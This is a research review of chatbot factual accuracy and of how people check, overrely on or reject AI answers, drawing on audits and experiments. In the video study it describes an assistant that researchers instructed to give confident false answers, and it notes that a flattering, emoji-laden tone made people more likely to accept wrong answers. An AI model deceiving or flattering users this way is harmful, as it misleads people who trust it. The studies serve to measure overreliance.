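Search makes less difference when the answer is probably in the training data. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) scored the accuracy of three models' answers to real users' factual questions, collected between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Web search significantly improved only Gemini's score. An LLM-based checker did the scoring, so some of the apparent errors may have been the checker's.

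False political stories are a harder test, because false and misleading pages may be among the first search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

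NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, and the chatbots failed less often, reversing the 2023 ranking on fact-checking. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. That standard is lenient, since users may not click on the one good link. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. The test compared only the tools and had no participants, so it can't show what people would have believed after using them.

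Chatbots did worse in other NewsGuard audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026), Lin and Blachez report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, while seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to respond. The audits used different claims and counted failures differently, so they don't establish a trend.

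Chatbots also still give inconsistent answers, like those about the emissions figure. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were accurate on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. But some models presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time or between different wordings of the same question.

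A growing share of the remaining errors comes from how models handle the pages they find. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected difficult questions whose answers change quickly, including some that experts had refined until leading models failed. GPT-5.4 did best of the 13 models in their main comparison, answering 70.1% correctly using search. Because the questions were chosen to be difficult, this figure doesn't estimate everyday accuracy. The leading models often retrieved all the evidence they needed but still gave the wrong answer because other pages conflicted with it.

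Sometimes the model doesn't open any pages. In one of Walters and colleagues' examples from August 2026, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website, so a user who followed the link might well have become more confident in the wrong answer.

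## When people check an AI answer, and what prompts them to

A user can catch a mistake like the one about PayPal only by checking another source or noticing that something looks wrong. The 2023 search experiment shows little about how often people do this, because Xu and colleagues prohibited other tools and did not report which participants had received a wrong answer. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments at Microsoft Research in which the researchers could compare each person's decision with the answers that person had received. They ran the experiments in spring 2023, and a preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, appeared that year.

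### A wrong number that nobody questioned

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant played the owner of a delivery service and chose between two SUVs in each of five rounds. The right choice was the car with more cargo space for its length, with all the seats behind the driver folded down. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other used a GPT-3.5-based tool that answered in prose but couldn't hold a conversation or link to sources.

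The first four pairs were easy for the model, and accuracy was similar, at 95% with the LLM tool and 92% with search. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers knew from earlier tests that the model tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up. In an invented example, one car holds 90 cubic feet with the seats folded and 47 with them up, while another of the same length holds 63 with the seats folded. The first car has more space with the seats folded, but a tool that compares 47 with 63 will pick the second.

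On this pair of cars, 47% of the LLM group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. The published statistics are consistent with 24 correct choices out of 51 in the LLM group and 27 out of 29 in the search group, so ten of the 90 recruits seem to be missing from the analysis. Even if all ten had been search users who chose the wrong car, the search group would still have done better, with 69% choosing correctly.

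The query record shows what happened to the 51 people in the LLM group:

| Queries on the fifth pair | People | Got a right answer and chose correctly | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

All the queries from the 11 most persistent users brought accurate responses, so these users had no error to catch. They probably asked for the measurements one at a time, since wrong answers were more common among people who asked more complex questions. Most of the 23 people who went wrong after a single query had pasted in the whole question, while the seven who got a right answer after one query tended to reword it. As with the Copenhagen date, whether people saw the error depended largely on how they asked. Nobody who saw it went back to ask about a particular car or measurement.

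The LLM users had little reason to check the answer. The wrong number was a real measurement of the car, its cargo space with the seats up, so it didn't look absurd, and the tool had mostly been right in the previous four rounds. Afterwards the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5, although more than half of the LLM users had just acted on a wrong number. This is better evidence of overreliance than the 70.8% figure from the 2023 search experiment because it connects each wrong choice to a wrong response, but it concerns only one error about one car.

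### Marking the doubtful numbers

In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM tool to compare three pairs of cars. The last pair again included the 4Runner. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence measurements highlighted in red, and a third also saw high-confidence measurements highlighted in green.

An LLM writes in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a measurement such as 47.2, the tool looked up the probability the model had given "47". It colored the number red if that probability was 50% or less and, for the third group, green if it was more. The researchers had to use GPT-3, an older model, because these probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

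On the hard pair, 26% of the people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marking and 58% of those who saw both colors. Each gain has a margin of error of a little over 20 points, but both are statistically significant. With either kind of marking, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

The marking worked mainly by prompting people to ask another question. It alerted them to a possible problem and showed them which number to ask about. In the plain-text group, 19 people began the hard comparison by asking about both cars and both measurements in one query, and only two of them followed up. With marking, 15 of 31 did. Only five of 24 had followed up on the previous pair, where the tool was mostly right, so most of the extra checking happened where it was useful. The checking took time, and people who saw marking sent an average of 3.0 to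 3.6 queries on the hard pair, compared with 2.2 in the plain-text group.

The experiment's setup favored the confidence marking. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard pair, so correct numbers tended to appear with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, and anyone who asked again could get the right figure. Outside the experiment, a user who asks the same model again may get the same mistake.

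The marking also fails if the model gives a wrong number a high probability. The probability measures how likely the model was to write the number, not how likely the number is to be true. If many web pages listed the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, a model trained on them might give that figure a probability of 90%. The tool would color it green, and the user would have less reason to check it than with no marking.

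Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not match how often a model is right, and that training on human preferences can widen the mismatch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a likely reason: human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct.

Later results on marking uncertainty in AI answers are mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, found that marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertainty about relations instead led people to click fewer links and search the web less, possibly because they treated the marking as a substitute for checking.

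Links to sources may be better at prompting people to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that verifiable sources reduce overreliance when the model is wrong and support reliance when it is right. But Si and colleagues found no significant gain from showing Wikipedia passages alongside a wrong explanation. In the *PaperTrail* summary, marking individual tokens often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them judge when to rely on the AI.

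### Having a second tool

People who have both tools can check one against the other, although ChatGPT users in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment relied less on primary web sources. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, having both tools gave results between those for each tool alone. The abstract of their revised paper gives no sample size, scores or rates of checking for this experiment, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

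According to the abstract, participants often picked the tool that suited the task, but they can't have done this perfectly. In the original experiment, someone who matched the chatbot group's average on the space and flight tasks and the search group's average on the summit task would have scored 9.39 overall, well above either group. Someone who picks a tool for each task, such as ChatGPT for the astronaut question and Google for the summit question, also uses both tools without checking one against the other.

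### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne studied the checking of AI answers directly in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and randomized which three of the six answers were right. A button opened Google results for the question. Participants could also question the chatbot or use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

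Of the participants, 82 (41%) opened ordinary web pages, meaning pages other than chatbots and AI summaries, for every one of the six questions, and 63 (32%) never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere, so they don't seem to have sensed which answers needed checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources, but they rated their trust after the task, so using this chatbot could have affected their ratings.

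When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only in certain circumstances, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others. Some of the rest may have varied their use of AI tools instead, but habit probably influences many people's checking more than they realize.

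The share of participants who checked the AI's answers is probably higher than it would be in everyday life. Participants had to install software that tracked their browsing, and most people who started the survey left at that point. The researchers also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it also removed the most obvious cases of overreliance.

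The odds that a participant chose correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right. Participants resisted some of its wrong answers, since the odds of agreeing with it were about three times as high when it was right. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This may reflect the questions more than web search itself, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and wrong answers that were common in search results. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which were tested in a better-known 2006 study. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily have found a page that gave the same answer.

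People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, and the researchers suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to verify answers. The evidence for this strategy is weak, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. The people who sought out other AI tools may just have been better at the task.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with a warm version, which used emojis and praised the question, as with a neutral one. Tone did not significantly affect accuracy, and only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions.

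### Skipping the video

Checking an AI answer should be easier when the source is on the same page. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested this with 917 people, who each answered nine questions about YouTube videos. The videos covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible, and lasted less than a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

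A control group had only the videos. Everyone else could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. For some of these people, the researchers told the assistant to give false but plausible answers in the last of three rounds, after two rounds of mostly correct ones. Accuracy on the longer videos, partly calculated from the published differences, was:

| Assistant | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
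|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving | 81% | 17% |

People who skipped the relevant part of the video did far better with a helpful assistant than with none, and far worse with a deceiving one. Participants chose whether to watch that part, so those who watched and those who skipped may differ in other ways. Combining the two groups avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants. By a rough calculation, about 75% of all answers on the longer videos were right without an assistant, and about 40% were right with the deceiving one.

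Møller and colleagues write that up to 51.3% of participants accepted false answers without checking the video. Their detailed results show that this figure is actually the share of answers (231 of 450) that people gave after asking the AI but not opening a video, whether or not they believed the AI. The assistant also gave a right answer about 10% of the time despite its instructions. The share of false answers that people accepted without opening a video must therefore be somewhat lower, though probably not by much, because few of the people who skipped the relevant part of the video answered correctly.

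People relied more on the AI as they gained experience with it. With the helpful assistant and longer videos, they consulted only the AI for 36.7% of answers in the first round and 58.8% in the third. A few people became suspicious of the deceiving assistant. In the last round with longer videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 13.8% of answers with the deceiving assistant and 9.9% with the helpful one. For short videos, the shares were 15.7% and 7.9%.

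People's confidence in their answers averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. Those who felt this sure of a wrong answer had little reason to open the video, even though it was one click away.

### Rejecting right answers

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting an AI system's answer when it is right. Prompting people to doubt every answer can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

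People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at avoiding its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Overall, they were slightly less accurate, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One reason may be that rejecting a right answer always leads to a mistake, while rejecting a wrong one helps only if the person then picks the right option from the other three.

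Underreliance matters more as models improve. If an AI judges 95 of 100 true-or-false claims correctly, someone who catches all five errors but also rejects ten correct verdicts makes ten mistakes, while someone who accepts every verdict makes five.

Yazan and colleagues also classify as underreliance searching the web for every question and always preferring the search results. Always preferring the search results fits the term, but checking an answer is different from rejecting it. Someone who checks a correct answer and then accepts it has lost some time but hasn't made a mistake.

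### What planted errors can show

In all these experiments except the one by Xu and colleagues, the researchers either planted wrong answers or made sure that people were likely to see one. This is sensible because real errors are scattered, so waiting for them would require a very large sample. It also lets researchers compare how different people respond to the same error.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put misinformation into a chatbot's responses while 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip, then looked for the misinformation in the finished work. People who let more of it through tended to skip careful reading of the task and to copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the misinformation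 anyway. Asking the same model a follow-up question is therefore weak evidence that someone checked its answer.

Experiments with planted errors measure how often people accept a wrong answer they are shown, but not how often real tools give one. Estimating the harm in everyday use requires both rates. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) makes a similar calculation, multiplying how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often the model is overconfident. For GPT-4o, the resulting risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

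If people accept 80% of wrong answers, a tool that is wrong 3% of the time will mislead them on 2.4% of questions, and one that is wrong 25% of the time will mislead them on 20%. For current chatbots with web access, 3% is a realistic error rate on simple facts, and 25% is realistic on false political stories.

The acceptance rate may also differ outside the experiment. Møller and colleagues instructed their deceiving assistant to sound certain and to mix false details with real moments from the videos. Ordinary errors may be less polished and easier to notice, but they may be harder to catch if they concern obscure subjects, where the user has no video to watch and the web has few good pages.
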